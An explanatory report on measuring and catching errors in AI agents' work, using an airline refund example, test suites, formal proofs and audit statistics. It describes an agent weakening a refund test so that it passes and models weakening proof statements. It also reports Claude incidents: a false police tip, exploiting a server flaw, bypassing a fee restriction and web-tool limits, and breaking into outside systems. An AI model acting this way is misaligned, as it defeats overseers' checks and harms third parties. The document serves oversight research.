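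The rules can be poor. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) cites earlier work by Vikram and colleagues in which models often wrote trivial rules, such as requiring a function to return the right type of value, or wrong rules that correct code would break.

### Testing the tests

Mutation testing measures how well a set of tests catches errors. A tool makes small changes to the code, such as replacing a minus with a plus, and runs the tests on each altered version. If the tests still pass, they would also miss a real error of that kind. The agent that edited a refund test made it accept any positive amount. Deleting the fee from correct code gives a refund of $686, and adding the fee instead of subtracting it gives $736. Both versions pass the edited test, which shows the developer that the test is too lenient.

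Yu and colleagues used a related method to strengthen SWE-bench's tests against plausible but wrong versions of developers' fixes. Their model could start from a correct fix, but a company that has just received a patch from its agent doesn't have one.

Tests do much worse when models write both the code and the tests. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, collected 73,785 faulty programs by five models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Almost any test input would reveal the fault in 59% of them. The researchers set these aside and kept only the hardest fault for each task, which left 6,066. They then assembled sets of AI-written tests that met one of three common standards:

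| Standard for the tests | Faults that produced a wrong output during a test |
|---|---|
| Run every statement in the code | 32.9% |
| Run both outcomes of every decision in the code | 38.9% |
| Expose as many altered versions of the code as possible (mutation testing) | 32.2% |

Under all three standards, the tests detected only about 1% to 2% of the faults. In most other cases where the code gave a wrong output, the test expected that output. A model that looks at faulty code while writing a test tends to treat the code's behavior as correct, for example by writing a test that expects a refund of $686 because that is what the code returns.

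Hiding the code and having models work out the expected results from the task description improved detection by only about 6.6% on average. These faults are deliberately hard, so tests would catch a much larger share of all the errors in such code. But a developer would probably find the easy errors anyway.

The result suggests that the airline's staff should write at least some of the expected answers themselves, based on the refund policy. A clerk can work out that a $686 fare with a $50 fee gives a $636 refund without reading any code. The agent should be able to run these tests but not change them. The airline could enforce this by using a separate copy for the final run that the agent cannot edit. The airline should also keep some tests hidden, because an agent that sees every test could write code that returns $636 for a $686 fare but is wrong for other fares.

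Protected tests have to be right, because the agent can't correct them. *SAFuzz* (2026) reports that, on average, 21% of the tests one AI tool wrote for each problem were invalid, meaning their expected output did not match the actual output. A test that has found a real bug shows the same mismatch, so someone has to work out whether the test or the code is wrong.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

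Formal verification can cover every possible input to a program, while a test covers only the inputs it tries. Someone states a property of the program in a mathematical language, and a person or a model writes a proof that the program has it. A small proof checker then verifies every step, so nobody has to read the proof or trust its author.

Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the startup Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source libraries in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. Anthropic turned the existing OSS-Fuzz tests into formal properties, and Claude proved them for the compiled programs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry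 Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and proved that no input under 64 megabytes to any of 239 entry points in the libraries can cause a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

This kind of proof is more useful when it also covers failed assertions. If the airline's refund program contained an assertion that a refund never exceeds the fare, a similar proof would show that no input within the limit can break that rule.

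Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that OSS-Fuzz had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. One bug let certain inputs to a widely used library overflow the memory set aside for them. Trying to prove the code correct can expose such a bug because the proof cannot be completed until the bug is fixed.

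The proofs assume a single-threaded program on a simplified model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor. They don't cover hardware faults or problems between threads, or show that a library's output is correct, so a library that returns the wrong number without crashing would pass. The older proof of seL4, the core of an operating system, took years but established much more because it showed that the code does exactly what its specification requires.

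RISC-V is less common than x86, the type of processor in most PCs and servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers a complete Linux program running on x86. Like Anthropic's proof, it applies to the compiled program, so a bug in the compiler (which translates source code into machine instructions) cannot invalidate it.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

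Suppose the airline proves that its refund program always returns the fare minus $50. But the airline's policy waives the fee when the airline itself cancels the flight, and whoever wrote the formal statement forgot this. Every passenger whose flight the airline cancels then gets $50 too little. The proof checker cannot find the error, because it compares the program only with the statement. Finding it would require comparing the statement with the policy, and if someone wrote the policy out formally, that version could also be incomplete.

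Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, separate this problem from a second one. Sometimes a model rewrites the program in a formal language and then proves things about its own version. That version may leave out an error path or simplify the program. When researchers asked Claude to describe how Etcd, a widely used data store, keeps its copies in agreement, it returned essentially the textbook version of the method. This description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored close to 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for matching the code.

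Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial interest in expert specifications being needed, but most of their evidence comes from other researchers. In one example, a model had to translate the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The model declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the statement applies to no numbers and the false claim becomes provable. In another study, the software accepted 89.5% of an agent's formal statements of graduate-level mathematics, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning.

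Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 290 machine-checked files in October 2026, and that about 38 of them did not state the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper.

Tolmach and Klaus warn that a developer who rewards an agent for completing a proof gives it an incentive to weaken the statement. The airline should therefore protect the statement from the agent, just as it protects the tests.

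A proof also depends on software that it doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test that ran generated inputs through a verified file-compression program and found a memory error in the runtime, the supporting software the program needs to run. A formally verified cryptographic library gave wrong outputs because of a bug in one of its internal components, according to Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of the library's developer.

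Comparing a formal model with the real program on many inputs can expose some mismatches. In the Anthropic project, Claude wrote a verified interpreter for part of the Python language, and the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both it and the standard interpreter. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the differences were known special cases. The airline could compare its formal refund rule with a few thousand past refunds handled by clerks, some of them probably for canceled flights.

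Someone still has to read the statement being proved. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, most of the human time went into revising Claude's definitions until people could read and check them, which was harder than writing the proofs. Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should state which property of the software they have proved and what the proof assumes, instead of calling the software "formally verified".

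### Directing the reader's attention

The finance director could have found the sixth error in the revenue report within seconds if the report had begun with "Revenue counted by date of payment". Few readers will look for an unstated assumption. The report can also list what the agent left out, such as 12 payments with no route. A program should compile this list from the row counts and logs, because an agent can't report a skipped file it hasn't detected.

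Showing what changed can also direct a reviewer's attention. If one route's revenue has doubled since last quarter while revenue on most others changed by less than 5%, the director knows where to look first. For code, a separate list of changes to the test files would draw a developer's attention to the weakened refund test. But a comparison with the last report can't expose an error that the agent makes every quarter, such as counting revenue by the wrong date.

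Marking unverified claims saves time if the marks are in the right places. Suppose a report contains 100 figures, five of them wrong, and the director has time to check 20. Checking 20 at random finds one error on average. If a program confirms 80 figures and marks the other 20 as unverified, and those 20 include four of the errors, checking them finds all four. The agent should not place the marks itself, because it would probably fail to mark the wrong figures it is confident about, and the director would then trust those figures more.

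Experiments give little reason to expect that citations and explanations alone will help readers catch more errors. Listing the agent's assumptions did not help Grunde-McLaughlin's participants find more errors, and comments did not help Kaufman's programmers. Whether Chanda's physicians resisted a wrong answer depended largely on whether they thought its sources supported it. A citation can therefore expose a wrong answer or make it more convincing, depending on how well the reader checks it. Where possible, a program should compare the figures with their sources, as with the source links, and leave the reader to check only those that don't match.

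### Work without a cheap check

Suppose the director next asks the agent which routes the airline should drop. Programs can check the revenue and cost figures in the answer, but no ledger or test can show whether the recommendation is right. If the airline drops a route and profits fall, the cause may be a bad recommendation or more expensive fuel. Keles similarly compares a database to a car's engine, whose function engineers can define precisely, and a user interface to its seat, whose quality no formula defines.

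Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended tasks. They point out that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily verified results. In their own first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents wrote. This is early evidence from a few papers, and the researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models. The reviewers caught the faults, but expert review is slow and expensive, and it is most useful to a company that already employs people who could do the work themselves.

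An agent's record on checkable work is therefore a poor guide to how well it will do on open-ended work. Suppose the agent gets 2% of its revenue reports wrong and checks catch 90% of those errors, so 0.2% of the reports contain an error that nobody notices. Impressed, the airline starts asking the agent for strategic advice. If 10% of that advice is wrong and staff catch only 20% of the errors, 8% of the advice contains an unnoticed error, which is forty times the rate for the reports.

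The airline can reduce the problem by separating the parts of a task that it can check from the part that needs judgment. The agent could calculate each route's costs, revenue and connecting passengers, with the same checks as in the revenue report, and set out the case for and against each route. The director would then decide. Programs could find most of the errors the agent might still make, but the director would be left with much of the work that the airline hoped to hand over.

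## How can an error rate nobody sees be measured?

The airline already has some counts of its agent's errors, from complaints, crash logs and the cases that clerks review, but these include only the errors that somebody noticed. Suppose the agent completes 10,000 refund requests in a month and gets 200 wrong. None of the errors causes a crash, clerks catch 120 in time, and 10 customers complain later. The airline then counts 130 errors, a rate of 1.3%, when the true rate is 2%.

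The recorded count can also fall when the checks get worse. If the clerks caught only 60 of the 200 errors, and the same share of the affected customers complained, the recorded total would drop from 130 to about 78. A manager could easily conclude that the agent had become more accurate.

Complaints also tend to miss errors in the customer's favor. A customer who gets too little money has a reason to call the airline, but one who gets a refund the fare rules did not allow usually doesn't. Reviews of flagged cases have a different bias, because the airline flags the cases it considers risky. In the earlier example, the riskiest 300 of 1,000 requests contained 70 of the 100 errors. A manager who looked only at those requests would estimate an error rate of 23% instead of 10% and would miss the other 30 errors.

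### Random audits and the rule of three

A random audit avoids these biases. A program picks completed requests at random. For each one, an auditor should work out the right refund from the fare rules and the booking before seeing the agent's answer, then compare it with the payment record. The program should pick the requests only after the usual checks are over, so that nobody treats them with special care. The sample should leave out any requests that the airline used to tune the agent, as Chatrath's group did when they tested each review threshold on cases they had not used to choose it.

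An agent may make errors even if audits find none. If its error rate is *e*, the chance that *n* random audits find no errors is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *e* is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. If 300 audits find no errors, the airline can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, because a higher rate would produce this result less than 5% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 audits without an error.

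Each error found raises the highest rate that the audit can't rule out:

| Errors found | Upper limit after 300 audits | Upper limit after 3,000 audits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.21% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 0.35% |

Even a good agent will often fail an audit that allows no errors. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, checking 3,000 requests will find no errors only 22% of the time. If the true rate is 0.01%, the chance is still only 74%. If checking a request takes as much work as handling it, at $6 each, 3,000 checks cost $18,000.

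The same audit can measure the error rate if the auditor counts every wrong refund, or the silent-error rate if the auditor counts only those the usual checks missed. The two counts together give the catch rate.

Auditors also miss errors. In the experiments with planted errors, reviewers caught only a third to a half of them. If the airline's auditor notices half of the errors, an audit of 300 requests that finds none supports an upper limit of 2% on the error rate, not 1%.

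### Auditing risky cases more often

Most randomly audited requests are simple ones that the agent got right. The airline can learn more from the same number of audits by auditing a larger share of risky requests, such as group bookings and large refunds, and then correcting for the imbalance when it estimates the overall error rate.

Suppose 10% of a year's requests are risky. The airline audits 500 of these and 500 of the rest, and finds 30 silent errors in the risky group (6%) and one in the other (0.2%). Adding the groups together would give 31 errors in 1,000 audits, or 3.1%, which is far too high because half of the sample is risky. Weighting each group by its share of all requests gives the right estimate:

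0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.78%

At these rates, the 1,000 audits give about as precise an estimate as 1,800 random ones. But the single error found among the simple requests counts nine times as much as an error among the risky ones. The estimate would be 0.60% if the auditors had found no errors among the simple requests, and 0.96% if they had found two.

The airline should never skip the simple group, because it contains the errors that the agent makes confidently on requests that look routine. Having to audit this group limits how much the method can save when the target is strict. To show that silent errors are below 0.1% of all requests, the airline would need about 2,700 clean audits in the simple group, even if it knew that the risky group contained no errors.

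### Planting known errors

Random audits are a slow way to measure the catch rate because they find few errors. If 1% of refunds are wrong, 1,000 audits will find about ten errors. If the clerks caught eight of those ten, the catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%.

Error seeding estimates how many errors go unseen by adding known errors on purpose. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed it in the early 1970s to estimate how many bugs remain in a program. Someone plants known bugs, and testers look for bugs without knowing which are planted. The share of planted bugs they find is used to estimate the share of real bugs they find.

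The airline could create 50 test bookings with wrong refunds and mix them into the clerks' usual work. If the clerks catch 30, their estimated catch rate is 60%. In the same month they caught 120 real errors, so the estimated number of real errors is 120 / 0.6, or 200, of which 80 went uncaught. With only 50 planted errors, the catch rate could plausibly be between 46% and 72%, which puts the number of uncaught errors between about 46 and 140. The airline would still learn much more from this estimate than from complaints.

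Airports do something similar with baggage screeners. Software adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray picture of a real bag, and the screener learns afterwards that it was a test. The test images measure what share of weapons screeners notice, but they also give screeners more targets to find. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so planting errors frequently may itself raise the catch rate. If so, the measured rate applies only while the planting continues.

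The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. If the airline planted refunds larger than the fare, clerks might catch 45 of the 50. The airline would then estimate that there were 133 real errors, 13 of them uncaught, when 80 were actually uncaught.

Planted errors are likely to be easier to find than real ones in several situations. Whoever plants them may choose mistakes the staff already know. The test bookings may share a giveaway, such as similar customer names. An agent's real error often comes with a consistent explanation, while a planted one may be a changed number that no longer fits the text around it. If automated checks run first, the real errors that reach the clerks are the ones those checks missed, so planted errors should have to pass the same checks.

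The best errors to plant are probably the agent's own past errors, copied into new bookings. Errors found in random audits are better for this than errors from complaints, because someone outside the airline has already noticed the latter. Planted errors can also be too hard to catch. OpenAI asked its contractors for subtle bugs when it tested CriticGPT, and the catch rate on such bugs could be lower than on ordinary mistakes.

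### Two auditors and the errors neither finds

The airline can also use capture-recapture, which requires no planted errors, to estimate how many errors its auditors missed. The method comes from the study of wild animals. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose two auditors separately check the same requests. One finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second auditor found 10 of the first auditor's 20 errors, which suggests a catch rate of 50%. If so, the second auditor's 15 errors are half of the total:

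estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together the auditors found 25 different errors, so about 5 remain unseen. Chance alone could put the total anywhere from 25 to about 36.

The calculation assumes that the errors one auditor finds are no easier for the other to find than the errors the first one missed. In practice, some errors are hard for everyone to find. Suppose a change in the refund policy that neither auditor has heard of causes 20 more errors. Both auditors miss all 20, so their lists don't change and the estimate is still 30. The true total is now 50, and 25 errors remain unseen instead of 5.

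The estimate can also be too low when auditors are able to find the hard errors but usually miss them. If each auditor has an 80% chance of catching each of 20 easy errors and a 10% chance of catching each of 40 hard ones, each will find about 20 errors, about 13 of which both will find. The estimate is again about 30, half the true total of 60.

Song's test of two AI reviewers shows how large this bias can be. The reviewers found 56 and 64 of the 150 planted errors, including 35 that both found, so capture-recapture would estimate about 17 unseen errors when there were actually 65.

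The estimate can also be too high if one auditor looks mainly for wrong amounts and the other mainly for broken rules, because their lists will overlap less than their skill would suggest. But two auditors with the same training and instructions are more likely to miss the same errors, so the airline should usually treat the estimate as a minimum.

### 72 days to find a false tip

Detection delay must be measured separately because an error rate does not measure how long errors last. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and described seeing someone near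 the scene. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police nine days after that, on October 7. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. Better monitoring would shorten the 72 days, but the nine days depended on how quickly Anthropic decided whom to tell.

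The tip never reached an investigator because the website had marked it as spam. It stayed in the site's records, but the police looked for it only after Anthropic contacted them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The spam filter prevented the harm without anyone learning of the error. A company that counts only errors with consequences would leave this one out, although the next false tip might reach an investigator.

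The incident was one of several in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In other cases, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. The company turned off live internet access for its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

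A search for past errors also misses any that are outside the records it covers. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the models could have reached the internet. In August, it identified transcripts of other tests with internet access and found a fourth incident in them, from January.

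Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. The known incidents served as a test of the search, much like planted errors, but there were only four. A search that catches 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time.

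Delays are easy to underestimate, because an error that nobody has found yet has no recorded delay. Suppose clerks find 30 of the airline's 50 planted errors within a day and another 5 after 20 days, but still haven't found the other 15 after a month. The average delay for the 35 found errors is under four days, but this leaves out the 15 with the longest delays. A more informative summary is that clerks found 60% within a day and that 30% remained after a month. Test bookings have no customers who might complain, so the airline could discover real underpayments sooner.

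The delay matters most when the same error repeats. If a faulty update makes the agent get an extra 1% of its 10,000 monthly refunds wrong, the airline will have about three more wrong refunds after one day and about 240 after 72 days.

### When an old audit no longer applies

Audit results reflect the agent, the requests and the checks in place at the time. If the airline switches to a new model, 3,000 clean audits of the old one are weak evidence of the new error rate. The same is true if it changes the prompt, the payment tool or the refund policy. The catch rate can also change, for instance when experienced clerks leave.

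After a model update, the airline can run the new version in a copy of the payment system, using requests that auditors have already checked. This takes little work because the right answers are known. It won't show how the agent handles requests that first arose after the audit.

If the mix of requests changes but the silent-error rate within each group of requests stays the same, the airline may be able to update its estimate without new audits. In the example with risky and simple requests, doubling the risky share to 20% would raise the overall silent-error rate from 0.78% to 1.36%.

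Errors on a new kind of request are harder to catch with a random audit. Suppose the airline introduces a fare that accounts for 1% of refunds, and the agent gets 30% of them wrong. A random audit of 300 requests has a 41% chance of finding none of those errors. The airline should therefore treat a new fare as a risky group and audit it separately from the first day.

Smaller audits every week can reveal changes that nobody announced. With a 2% error rate, 100 random audits a week find about two errors on average. If the airline investigates whenever a week produces six or more, false alarms will occur less than once a year on average. If the error rate doubles to 4%, the alarm will take almost five weeks on average to go off, and if it triples to 6%, it will take less than two.

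### What a deployment should report

The airline's monthly report could look like this. The agent received 12,500 requests, escalated 2,500 and completed 10,000. Auditors checked 1,000 of the completed requests at random and found 20 errors, of which the clerks had caught 12. The airline also planted the 50 errors described above.

| Measure | Estimate | Plausible range (95% confidence) | Source |
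|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate among completed requests | 2.0% | 1.3% to 3.1% | 20 errors in 1,000 random audits |
| Catch rate | 60% | 46% to 72% | 30 of 50 planted errors caught |
| Escalation rate | 20% | exact for the month | Count of all requests |
| Detection delay | 30% of errors still unfound after 30 days | 19% to 44% | 15 of 50 planted errors |

The random audit gives a second estimate of the catch rate: 12 of 20 errors, also 60%. Its range is wider, at 39% to 78%, but it comes from real errors. If the clerks had caught 90% of the planted errors and only 60% of the audited ones, the airline would have reason to suspect that its planted errors were too easy to catch.

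The audit also measures the silent-error rate directly. The clerks missed 8 errors in 1,000 requests, or 0.8%, with a range of 0.4% to 1.6%. This is better than multiplying the error rate by the share of planted errors missed, because it doesn't depend on how realistic the planted errors were. The airline should record the model version, the dates, and the kinds of request in the sample next to the figures, so readers can tell whether the figures still apply.
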